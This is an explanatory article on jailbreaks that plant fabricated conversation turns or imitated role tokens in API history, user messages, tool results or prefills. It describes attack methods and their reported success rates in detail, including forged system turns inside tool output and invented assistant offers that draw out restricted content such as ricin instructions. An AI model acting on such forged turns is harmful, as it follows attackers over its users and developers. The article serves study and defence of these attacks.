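# Fabricated dialogue turns and imitated role tokens in jailbreaks of language models

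## How a chat model is told who said what

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker invents earlier exchanges in which the model seems to have already complied, or imitates the marks that separate one speaker from the next, so that the attacker's text appears where the model's own answers would. These attacks rely on a chat model receiving a conversation as a single run of text, with labels marking who is speaking.

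A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until a stop signal appears. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on text laid out as conversations, but the chat model still generates text one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for language models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

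### From a list of messages to one sequence

An application usually holds a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role. The common roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), user, and assistant (the model's answers). Reasoning models add a role for their intermediate reasoning, and models that use tools add one for tool results.

The chat template is the fixed format that turns this list into the one sequence the model reads. It inserts role tokens, which are reserved tokens, or short runs of them, that mark where a role begins or ends. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the sequence for a single user message as

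x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here b opens a turn, r₁ names the user role, m is the message, e closes the turn, r₂ names the assistant role, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. The sequence ends just after r₂, with an assistant turn open and empty, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Hugging Face warns that if the assistant turn isn't opened, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A caller can also put the first words of the answer after r₂ for the model to continue. This is called a prefill, and developers use it for ordinary purposes such as making the model answer in a particular data format.

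Templates vary even between models built on the same base model, such as the older chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The Mistral template puts a marker on either side of each user message and leaves the assistant's text unmarked, while the Zephyr template labels both speakers. Either model performs far worse with the wrong markers.

OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models use a more elaborate format, which the company calls harmony. It has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and the model should prioritize them in that order when instructions conflict. Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header, which names the role, from the content, and 200007 ends the message. Assistant messages also carry a channel label, which separates the model's reasoning from the answer meant for the user.

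In that format, the model ends an answer with a stop token, number 200002. OpenAI tells developers to replace that token with the ordinary end-of-message token before adding the answer to the next prompt, and to drop the reasoning that led to the answer unless the model was in the middle of using a tool. The model therefore reads an edited copy of its earlier answer, and nothing in the copy records that the model generated it. Text that somebody typed and labelled "assistant" has exactly the same form.

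### A reserved token and the same characters typed out

Developers write role tokens as text in a chat template. The token that opens the assistant's turn may be written as `<|assistant|>`, and anyone can type those characters into a message. Whether they then act as a role token depends on the tokenizer, the program that converts text into token numbers.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model from that year. By default, the tokenizer turned the typed assistant marker into the single reserved number 32001. With an option added in August 2023 that splits special tokens, the same characters became six ordinary tokens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned about the default and likened it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. PyTorch's documentation,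 by contrast, includes a tokenizer set to encode any special token in its input as regular text.

Sources differ on how much role markers influence a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that carry no trained meaning of their own. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that they carry considerable authority. They studied agents, models that act through tools, and gave the attacker control of one tool result. Inside that result, a forged block closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction and then reopened a user turn. An attack counted as successful if the model then called the tool that the attacker had named.

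The researchers kept the characters fixed and encoded the forged markers as reserved tokens in one condition and as ordinary tokens in the other. The ordinary encoding splits the markers, which lengthens the sequence by 7 to 33 tokens, and the extra length alone might disturb a model. To control for this, they kept the reserved markers and split ordinary words elsewhere until the lengths matched. Compared with this control, the ordinary encoding cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

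On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the gap was only 8 points. The model recognized the forged turn from its wording while reasoning, and the gap widened to 50 points when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. So typed-out markers are weaker than reserved ones on these models, but a model that reasons about the text can still treat them as a change of speaker. The Qwen result also helps explain why Deng and colleagues had found no effect in an earlier test on the same model, where the probability they tracked was already at 100% and moved only to 99.99%.

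Zhan and colleagues traced the effect to the marker's learned vector, the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. Averaging the vectors of the six or so ordinary pieces did not reproduce the effect. On Llama-3.1, however, substituting the vector of the nearest ordinary token restored the attack, so an attacker can look for substitutes that a filter for reserved tokens would miss. In every pair they tested, the chat-trained model showed a stronger preference for the reserved marker than its base model did. Chat training therefore strengthens the effect of these tokens, contrary to the textbook description. The experiments concern agents that obey planted instructions, so the size of the gap may differ for invented assistant answers.

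The splitting option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. In 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which serve 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, it does not split the markers around tool output.

### What training attaches to each role

The first stage of chat training is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model example conversations and adjust its parameters so that the desired tokens become more probable. The quantity they push down, the loss, is

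L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it on the strength of everything before it. The weight wₜ is normally 1 for tokens in assistant messages and 0 for all others. Setting the rest to zero is called loss masking. Its effect is that the model learns to write like the assistant in the examples and gets no direct practice in writing like the user. Masked text still counts as context, however: the user's question gets no score, but the answer's score depends on it.

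Developers differ on which assistant turns to train on. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. For the version that answers directly, the training loss covers every assistant turn. For the reasoning version, it covers only the final assistant turn and the reasoning attached to it, with earlier turns as context. To get more out of long conversations, the developers move this target from one assistant turn to the next, which yields up to five training samples per conversation. The reasoning version is thus trained to write the next answer based on assistant answers that someone else supplied.

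Some training stages don't use masking. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pre-training and chat training that computes the loss over all tokens, including prompts.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, set out what a model can pick up about each role from this kind of training, together with the reinforcement learning that usually follows:

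- System text is authoritative. The training examples show the assistant obeying it, and it never asks for anything bad.
- User and tool text comes from outside. It may contain errors, rudeness or harmful requests, and it does not follow the model's own habits.
- Assistant text is what training optimizes. It usually resembles the model's own output, and it follows instructions while keeping within limits on harmful content.

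*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the assistant label as a signal that the text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. The label is intended to work this way, but it can differ from the perceived role, which is the role the model's internal activations assign to the text.

According to Zhao and colleagues, developers still add most safety behaviour after pre-training. Safety fine-tuning often concentrates on refusals, and the standard example fits the same scheme, with a harmful request in the user's turn and a refusal in the assistant's. A conversation in which the assistant has already complied a dozen times and should now refuse differs from that example. Ackerman and Panickssery built such conversations for their fine-tuning and computed the loss on the final reply, where the assistant breaks the pattern.

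### Who keeps the history

A model has no memory of a conversation after it answers, so to interpret a follow-up question it needs the earlier questions and answers again. Many providers leave this to the caller, the program that sends requests through the provider's API (the interface through which software uses the model). Such an API is stateless, so every request must contain the whole conversation so far.

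Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs the caller to add each of Claude's replies to the list of messages as an assistant message and send the longer list with the next request. It also states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Google's *Manage application history* likewise makes the application responsible for storing messages, and advises developers to select the relevant part of a long history for each call.

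With this design, the provider does not have to store conversations, and developers can trim a long exchange or open one with sample answers in the style they want. But the server does not check the client-supplied history, meaning the earlier messages that arrive with the request. Anthropic now offers a beta alternative called message threads, in which the server keeps the conversation and the caller sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

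### A history in rhyme

A caller sends five messages to a model that normally answers in plain prose, and none of them asks for verse. The first (q₁) has the role user and asks why the sea has tides. The second (a₁) has the role assistant and reads, "The moon leans down and tugs the sea, so water climbs the waiting quay." The third (q₂) has the role user and asks why leaves turn yellow. The fourth (a₂) has the role assistant and reads, "The green departs as days grow cold and leaves behind the hidden gold." The fifth (q₃) has the role user and asks how bees find their way home.

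In the notation used above, the model reads

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ q₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ q₂ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ q₃ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

The caller wrote both couplets, and the model has not yet answered anything in this conversation. Every marker is genuine, because the template inserted it in the usual way, and only the attribution of a₁ and a₂ to the model is false.

If the model now explains bee navigation in a couplet, it has picked up the rhyming through in-context learning, the ability of language models to follow a pattern in the prompt without any change to their parameters. The usual example is a prompt with pairs of English and French words, after which the model translates the next English word. Each invented question and its answer is a demonstration, or shot, so the rhyming history has two. Many-shot jailbreaking works the same way, but with tens to hundreds of demonstrations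 in which the assistant complies with harmful requests.

One of the two main ways researchers measure the result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered. For the rhyming model, the equivalent would be the share of new questions answered in verse. The ASR depends heavily on the judge. Jiang and colleagues used two judges, a check for stock refusal phrases and another model trained to recognize harmful content. In one of their 2024 tests, on an early open model called Vicuna, the phrase check gave a rate of 90.6% and the trained model gave 40.4% for the same attack. The phrase check counts a rambling or irrelevant answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they were judged in similar ways.

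The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the model finds a given answer, and lower means more probable. For an answer y of T tokens after a context c, the average per token is

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, an answer scores about 0.69 if each of its tokens had a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if each had a probability of one tenth. This is the same loss used in fine-tuning, applied to an answer the researcher wrote in advance. To test the rhyming model, a researcher would write a couplet about bees and track its score as the invented history grows. The score can fall steadily while the model still answers in prose, so NLL is useful for detecting small shifts but is a poor measure of whether an attack works. For that reason, Ackerman and Panickssery treat it as a proxy and also have the model write its own answers, which two other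 models judge.

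## What counts as a fabricated turn, and how it reaches the model

A fabricated turn is a user or assistant message that someone presents as part of the conversation although it never occurred. In the rhyming history, the couplet about tides is fabricated because the caller wrote it and presented it as an earlier answer. The question before it is also fabricated, since no one ever asked the model that question.

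The same invented history can reach a model by several routes, which differ in who can use them and in the token sequence the model receives.

| Where the invented text stands | Who can put it there | How the token sequence compares with a genuine conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In the assistant field of client-supplied history | A caller of the API | It can be identical |
| In one user message, with plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" | Anyone who can send a message, including the user of a chat page | The whole dialogue lies inside a single user turn |
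| In one user message, with role tokens that the tokenizer lets through | The same people, if the application does not filter those tokens | It can be identical |
| In the output of a tool | The author of a web page, email or file that an agent reads | The dialogue starts inside a tool result; with role tokens, the result appears to end early and new turns to follow |
| At the start of the current answer (prefill) | A caller whose API allows it, or anyone who runs the model themselves | It matches an answer that the model has begun on its own |

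### An assistant message in the history

If a model really had answered the questions about tides and leaves with those two couplets, the application would send the same five messages as it does when the caller invents the couplets, and the model would receive the same token sequence x. The model's probabilities for the next token depend only on x, so they must be the same in both cases, however well the model is trained on role tokens.

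The content is the only remaining clue to who wrote the turn. A model that nearly always explains tides in prose would give the couplet a high NLL after that question, which suggests that someone else wrote it. This evidence is weak, because models sometimes produce unlikely answers, and an odd style may have a cause that is no longer in the history, such as an earlier request for verse that the application trimmed. An invented answer in the model's usual style gives no evidence of who wrote it.

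OpenAI (2024) defined assistant messages as "sampled from the language model" in the May 2024 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The same document let the application set the role label, so the definition holds only if the application labels messages correctly. The current API reference, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, describes assistant messages only as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

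Reasoning is a partial exception, because some providers encrypt it and a caller can't easily make up the encrypted record. OpenAI by default returns a model's intermediate reasoning in encrypted form for the caller to send back with the next request, and some models can then read their reasoning from earlier turns. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted record, which Gemini 3 models require when they call functions in outside software. But OpenAI also accepts assistant messages that contain only text, so a fabricated history of plain questions and answers can still match a genuine one.

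### A dialogue typed into one message

The user of a chat page can't write to the assistant field. To present the rhyming history, they have to put all five messages into the box for user text, and the model reads

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ (the whole dialogue) ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Fabricated turns placed inside a user message form an embedded dialogue. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the model's template and can only send user messages. They describe a dialogue's format as having four parts: role tags that name the speakers, a content separator between a tag and its message, a role separator between one speaker's message and the other's, and a turn separator between one exchange and the next.

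The strings an attacker chooses for these parts need not be the model's own markers. Wei and colleagues argue that a model infers who spoke from the general look of the text rather than by parsing it with strict rules. In their simplest example, a message to ChatGPT contained an invented assistant reply consisting of the letters a to p, and ChatGPT then reported those letters as its previous response.

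They turned this example into a measurement. The model first has a short genuine conversation. The next message contains a different, invented dialogue and asks the model to repeat its most recent reply. For the model's answer a and a candidate reply m, the score is

S(a, m) = |tokens of m that also occur in a| / |tokens of m|

The attempt succeeds if the score is above 0.5 for the invented reply and below 0.5 for the genuine one. The response retrieval rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It tests whether the model treats the invented history as real more directly than the attack success rate does, because a model may answer a harmful request for other reasons. Even so, a model that repeats the invented reply might only be following the prompt without treating that history as real.

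Labels matter even without any reserved tokens. Wei and colleagues changed parts of the input to Llama-2 to estimate how much each part contributed to the invented reply. The tags and separators mostly made that reply more likely in one format and less likely in another. In an automated search, a second language model proposed and revised formats, and it found some that worked but looked different from the target model's own template. A filter that checks only for the official markers would miss these. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024.

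Typing role tokens into a message can produce the same input as client-supplied history. The template already puts an opening marker before the user's message and a closing marker after it. If the message supplies the markers that belong in between, and the tokenizer converts them to reserved tokens, the model receives the same input x as it would from a genuine five-message conversation. A person on an ordinary chat page would then have as much control over the history as an API caller. The person has to know the template, and the application has to let the characters through. OpenAI was already rejecting requests that contained its special tokens when Wei and colleagues wrote.

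### A dialogue inside a tool result

An agent that reads web pages, emails or files also receives text from people who have no access to the conversation. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave the attacker control over only the content of one tool result. The attacker can't see the user's request or the agent's instructions, and can't reply to the agent. That would normally rule out persuasion over several turns, so the attacker writes both sides of the conversation in advance.

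The researchers compared four versions of the planted text. The first was a bare instruction with an attention-grabbing opening. The second put that opening in a forged system turn and the instruction in a forged user turn, using the target model's role tokens. The third and fourth placed the instruction in an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user explains why the action is needed and the assistant agrees to carry it out. The third marked the turns with plain labels, and the fourth used role tokens.

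They tested the versions on six open models with two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which measure how often an agent carries out planted instructions. The average success rates were:

| Planted text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, plain text | 15% | 5% |
| Instruction, role tokens | 46% | 32% |
| Dialogue, plain labels | 8% | 20% |
| Dialogue, role tokens | 52% | 39% |

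With plain labels, the invented dialogue did worse than the bare instruction on InjecAgent and better on AgentDojo, where Qwen-3 alone accounts for half of the 20%. Role tokens made a much larger and more consistent difference, but most of their effect appears even when the planted text contains no assistant turn. Adding the dialogue, in which the assistant agrees, raised success by only another 6 or 7 points. The main cause is therefore probably the authority of the forged system and user turns, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of invented assistant answers.

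The effect also varied a lot between models. On AgentDojo, adding role tokens to the dialogue raised the success rate from 4% to 56% on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 12% to 14% on Kimi-K2 and from 24% to 25% on Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute the Grok-2 result to its template, which has little more than a light separator between roles. That can't explain the small gain on Kimi-K2, where role tokens raised the success rate of the bare instruction from 6% to 29%.

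Text written with one model's role tokens also worked on other models, including closed ones whose templates are secret. The target model acts on the text even though the forged markers differ from those in its genuine conversations.

### The first words of the answer

A prefill is an unfinished turn. To get a rhyme this way, the caller drops the four earlier messages, asks how bees find their way home, and starts the answer with p = "The bees keep compass by the sun,". The model reads

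x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ q₃ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ p

and continues after the comma. If the model had produced that line itself, it would be reading exactly the same sequence.

In a jailbreak, the prefill is usually an opening that agrees to a harmful request. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) explains that this might work because pre-training teaches a model to write coherent text, and an agreement followed by a refusal is less coherent. The most likely continuation of a harmful request may be a refusal, but adding the agreement plausibly makes an answer the most likely continuation.

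They tried three simple wordings of the agreement on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if any of the three worked. With no attack, each of the three open models refused over 93% of the requests. With the prefills, the attack success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Small changes in format had large effects. On Qwen, the standard wording reached 61%, while a version with slightly different punctuation reached 98%. The standard wording starts with "Sure", which none of the models naturally uses to start an answer, and this mismatch may partly explain why it was weaker.

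Gemma often continued the prefilled agreement and then refused, sometimes so abruptly that the answer contradicted itself. So a model can refuse even after a prefill that agrees to the request, and some developers now train models to do this. The three models in this test are small and had no such training, so the figures apply to undefended models, not to the strongest current ones.

The same paper tests whether text has more influence in the assistant's turn than in the user's. For each turn, an automated search looked for a string that would make agreement likely when placed there. On Llama, ASR was up to 64 percentage points higher with the string in the assistant's turn, but the two searches had targeted different agreement phrases. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used the same phrase for both, the gap almost vanished on Llama and Gemma and stayed clear only on Qwen.

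### What the providers accept

As of autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept assistant turns that the caller wrote. Prefill is less widely available than a year earlier.

OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* includes an example headed "Manually construct a past conversation". OpenAI can also store a conversation on its servers, but that doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the assistant's part, because the caller can fill a new conversation with up to 20 initial items at a time, including assistant messages, according to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*. OpenAI's reference describes assistant messages as coming from earlier interactions, not as the start of the next answer.

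Anthropic used to recommend prefill, in which a request ends with a partial assistant message for Claude to continue. In 2025, Anthropic's *Working with messages* covered it under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth", and *Prefill Claude's response* suggested it for controlling the output format or keeping Claude in character during role-play. Prefill was already unavailable with extended thinking. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's *Errors* listed five models that reject it: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's autumn reference, *Create a Message*, still describes prefill for models that support it. Other models return an error.

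Anthropic does check where assistant text came from in one narrow case. When a model refuses partway through an answer, Anthropic may issue a token that lets the caller retry on another model, with the text written before the refusal as a prefill. The token is valid for five minutes. By default, the server rejects the retry unless it matches the original request and the partial text.

Google's interface uses the role name "model" for the assistant, and *Generate content with the Gemini API* says to use that role to insert the model's messages into a conversation. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce that requests ending in a "model" turn will fail for a newer release of the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models.

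Restrictions like these apply only to the last message, so the rhyming history, which ends with a user's question, is still a valid request. They also don't affect people who run open models themselves, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that several hosting companies still offer prefill for such models.

### Hard cases

Developers often put sample exchanges in the history to show a model what they want. A publisher of children's books might send a history of rhyming answers with every request so that its readers get answers in verse. Those rhyming answers are harmless, but they are still fabricated turns, because the publisher presents them as earlier answers and no model gave them. "Fabricated" describes where a turn came from, and whether it belongs to an attack depends on the behaviour it demonstrates. A provider that banned all fabricated turns would also ban this use.

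An edited answer is harder to classify. If the model explains tides in prose and the user rewrites the explanation as a couplet before asking about leaves, the rewritten message is fabricated because the model never sent it. On a strict reading, a corrected spelling mistake would also count, so a more sensible test is whether the edit changes what the model appears to have claimed or agreed to. Shortening a history is different because the remaining messages are genuine, though a careful selection of them can still mislead.

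A conversation may also begin with one model and continue with another. It contains no fabricated turns, since the user and the first model exchanged every message. But the second model receives answers under the assistant label that it did not write, as with the rhyming history. If the first model refuses less often, its genuine answers could act as demonstrations for the second. Providers allow for such transfers. Google's *Thought signatures* lets a caller skip signature validation, as a last resort, when the history comes from a model that doesn't produce signatures. Anthropic's retry token has one model continue an answer that another began. Verifying that an exchange took place therefore doesn't establish that the current model wrote the answer.

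Finally, a user might paste the rhyming dialogue into a message and ask for a summary. The text can be identical to an embedded dialogue, labels included, but it contains no fabricated turns because the user presents it as a document about some other conversation. Only the surrounding words make the difference, and a model can misread them and treat the quotation as part of its own conversation history. The retrieval test would expose this mistake, because the model would give the couplet about leaves when asked for its own last reply. If the user pastes a raw log that still contains a template's markers, and the tokenizer converts them, the quoted messages become separate turns even though nobody meant to deceive the model.

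## What one invented exchange can do

A caller may need only one invented exchange, rather than the two invented couplets, to get verse from the model. In this exchange, the user asks why the sea has tides, and the assistant replies with a sentence about the moon and offers to explain the rest in rhyme. The caller's last message is "yes". If the model then writes a poem, it is acting on an offer it never made, and the only message that mentions rhyme is labeled as the assistant's.

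*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack, a jailbreak that uses one invented exchange. An invented assistant message discusses a sensitive subject, offers restricted information about it and ends with a yes-or-no question. The user's reply accepts the offer. The attack needed neither a long context nor an automated search.

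Russinovich and Salem tried this on 18 models with 11 tasks, ranging from a profane rant about inflation to instructions for making the poison ricin. They ran five independent trials of each task and counted it as a success if any trial produced the restricted content. They checked all the outputs by hand.

Nearly all the models were vulnerable, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in early 2025. Most successful tasks needed only one trial. Explicit sexual content was the hardest to obtain and took up to five trials on some models. Newer models were not reliably more resistant, since the attack failed on every task against the two Llama-2 models from 2023 but worked against the later Llama-3.1 models.

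The experiment shows that a very short invented history can get restricted content out of many models, but not how often it does. If one trial succeeds with probability p, at least one of five succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A model that complied in only 13% of trials would therefore fail about half of the tasks. The many first-trial successes suggest that the per-trial rates were often higher, but Russinovich and Salem don't report them. Each kind of content also has only one task, so a single task changes a model's result by 9 percentage points.

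A more serious problem is that they report no results for direct requests. Some of these models might write a profane rant or a fight scene for anyone who asks, in which case the invented turn contributed nothing, though it is much less likely that they would all explain how to make ricin. The experiment also has no control that puts the same words in the user's message, so we can't tell whether the assistant label matters. The model might instead comply because the subject has already come up, or because the last message is a bare "yes", which it wouldn't recognize as a harmful request.

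Russinovich and Salem add, without giving figures, that once a model had complied on one topic, it seemed more likely to provide related details. By then, the history also contains a harmful answer that the model actually wrote, so the later compliance may not depend on the invented one.

### The same dialogue in one user message

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, ran the missing control, although with longer dialogues. In their automated search, one model writes an invented conversation that ends in a harmful request, the target model answers, and a third model rates the answer from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions, and a 5 means a guide a novice could follow. The search uses these ratings to shape the next round of invented conversations.

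They took 50 harmful requests and four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B) and presented the same content in different ways. The average results were:

| What the model received | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The final request alone | 37.5% | 9% |
| The whole dialogue in one user message | 73.5% | 29% |
| The dialogue as separate turns | 97.5% | 90% |

Much of the effect comes from the words themselves. Putting the dialogue inside a single user message nearly doubled the share of answers rated 4 or 5, and splitting it into separate turns added another 24 points. Separate turns made a much larger difference for the most harmful answers, those rated 5. On Qwen3-8B, for example, 94% of answers to the single message were rated 4 or 5, but only 22% were rated 5. With separate turns, 98% were rated 5.

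The comparison probably overstates the effect of the turns. The search ran up to 100 attempts per request and favoured dialogues that worked as separate turns, with no equivalent search for dialogues that worked as one message. Most of the dialogues also began with a system message, so merging everything into one user message removed the system label as well as the assistant labels. The baseline is uncertain too, because the paper gives two figures for direct requests to gpt-oss-120b, 0% in one experiment and 48% in another. The experiment makes it plausible that separate turns matter, but it can't isolate the effect of a single assistant turn.

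Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate. On gpt-oss-120b, the search found an answer rated 4 or 5 for 40% of the requests within 10 attempts and for 90% within 100.

### An agreement or an unfinished task

In the Context Compliance Attack, the assistant appears to have offered help. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two other kinds of invented answer. The first adapts prefill, an attack that starts the model's current answer with an agreeable opening. Meng and colleagues put that opening in an earlier, finished assistant turn instead, and the next user message complains that the answer stopped too soon. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) later examined prefill itself in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, which they describe as the largest study of the attack so far.

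In the second kind, the assistant appears to have done a text-editing task badly, and the user asks it to try again. Doing the task properly leads the model to the harmful question, so any harmful answer comes late in its output. This version grew out of a finding on two Llama models that an agreeable opening became more probable when a harmless paragraph separated it from the harmful request, even though the paragraph didn't fit the conversation.

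They tested ten models, eight of them open, against four earlier jailbreaks that disguise or rewrite the request in a single message. LlamaGuard-2, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, judged the answers. These are the success rates for some of the models, with one attempt per request:

| Model | Agreement | Unfinished task | Best earlier jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3% | 47% | 37% |
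| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 65% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 29% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% | 48% |

On eight of the ten models, one of the two invented histories beat all four earlier jailbreaks. These results also depend on the judge. With the newer LlamaGuard-3 as judge, the unfinished task's success rate on GPT-4o was 74% instead of 53%, and an earlier jailbreak did best on Llama-2-7B.

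Both versions also replace the system prompt and add two invented exchanges in which the assistant promises not to refuse, so these rates don't measure the effect of the invented answer alone. Meng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, the agreement version's rate fell from 57% to 1% without the new system prompt, to 37% without the promises, and to 14% without the invented answer and the complaint about it. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate stayed at about 80% or higher whichever part they removed. The invented answer therefore contributes on both models, but on Llama-3-8B it has almost no effect unless the attacker also controls the system prompt.

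Both this attack and the Context Compliance Attack end with a harmless-looking user message, which can mislead a filter. Meng and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Gemma-2-9B and tested them on OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for harmful content. All of the agreement attacks passed, while none of the earlier jailbreaks had a pass rate above 66%. The researchers attribute this to the last message, in which the user only asks the assistant to improve its previous answer.

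### A marker and a few agreeable words

In *Virtual Context*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) used less invented text than any of these attacks. They typed the role token that separates the user's text from the answer into the user's message, and followed it with a short agreement to the request. They wanted the model to treat the agreement as the start of its own answer. The five models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral and Llama-2-70B) are all old by now.

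Used alone, the method raised the average attack success rate from about 1% to 55%. The rate rose from 0% to 43% on GPT-4 and from 1% to 50% on Llama-2-70B. The researchers also added the method to four existing jailbreaks, which raised the average rate for each by 18 to 55 percentage points. However, one long, hand-written jailbreak did worse with the addition on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

These gains may be smaller than they look. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, this kind of check gave a success rate more than double that of a trained judge. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Adding the method to AutoDAN, a jailbreak that evolves long prompts automatically, raised the average success rate from 38% to 75%. The average harm rating rose only from 3.41 to 3.43, which suggests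 that the models refused less often without giving much more harmful answers.

The results on GPT-4 also fit poorly with the proposed explanation. Zhou and colleagues didn't know that model's role tokens and used one from GPT-2 instead. If GPT-4 had mistaken the agreement for its own words, many of its answers should have continued to agree. With AutoDAN, none of its answers opened with an agreement, yet the success rate rose from 19% to 84%. Something else must account for much of that increase. One possible cause is the disguised wording of the request, which appears in the published example for Llama-2-70B and which the researchers say improved their results.

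### How much the invented answer has to contain

None of these attacks needs a complete harmful answer in the history. The Context Compliance Attack uses a discussion of the subject and an offer to say more. Virtual Context and the first version of the Dialogue Injection Attack use little more than an agreement to help. The unfinished task uses even less, since the invented assistant has agreed only to edit some text. This sets up the task, and the harmful question emerges only as the model works through it. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues describe an earlier method, Response Attack, that goes further than all of these by having another language model write a mildly harmful answer for the history.

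More explicit content doesn't consistently work better. Llama-2-7B resisted the offer on all 11 tasks and the agreement on 97% of requests, but the unfinished task worked on it almost half the time. Gemma-2-9B was far more vulnerable to the agreement than to the unfinished task. Training against a particular attack may explain part of this. The agreement worked on 57% of requests to Llama-3-8B and on none to Llama-3.1-8B, and Meng and colleagues suspect that the developers had fixed that weakness in between. If so, the fix was narrow, because the unfinished task worked slightly better on the newer model.

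We can't tell from these studies which content works best, because each changes the invented answer together with something else, such as the system prompt or the wording of the request, and they use different judges. A fair test would compare an offer, an agreement, a frame and a harmful answer, each placed in the same assistant turn, with the final request and everything around it unchanged.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

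Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also sent 40 of the dialogues that had worked best on gpt-oss-120b to closed models, without adapting them. Counting answers rated 4 or 5 as successes, the success rate was 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker who ran the search directly on the Claude models might do better. The rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that newer models can also be vulnerable to fabricated histories.

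Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested a different use of invented history on 17 models. Each of the 100 scenarios lists three harmful past actions, and the model must choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. In one, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and studied from it, and must decide whether to tell the instructor. The past actions appear as plain text in the user message, so the test concerns the content of the history rather than the assistant label.

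With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, so part of the original rate reflects the options' position in the list.

He then added one sentence to the system prompt that told the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. The same four Claude and GPT models now chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Smaller models from the same companies changed much less, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14%. When the history contained safe actions instead, no model exceeded 8%, so the sentence alone doesn't produce the effect.

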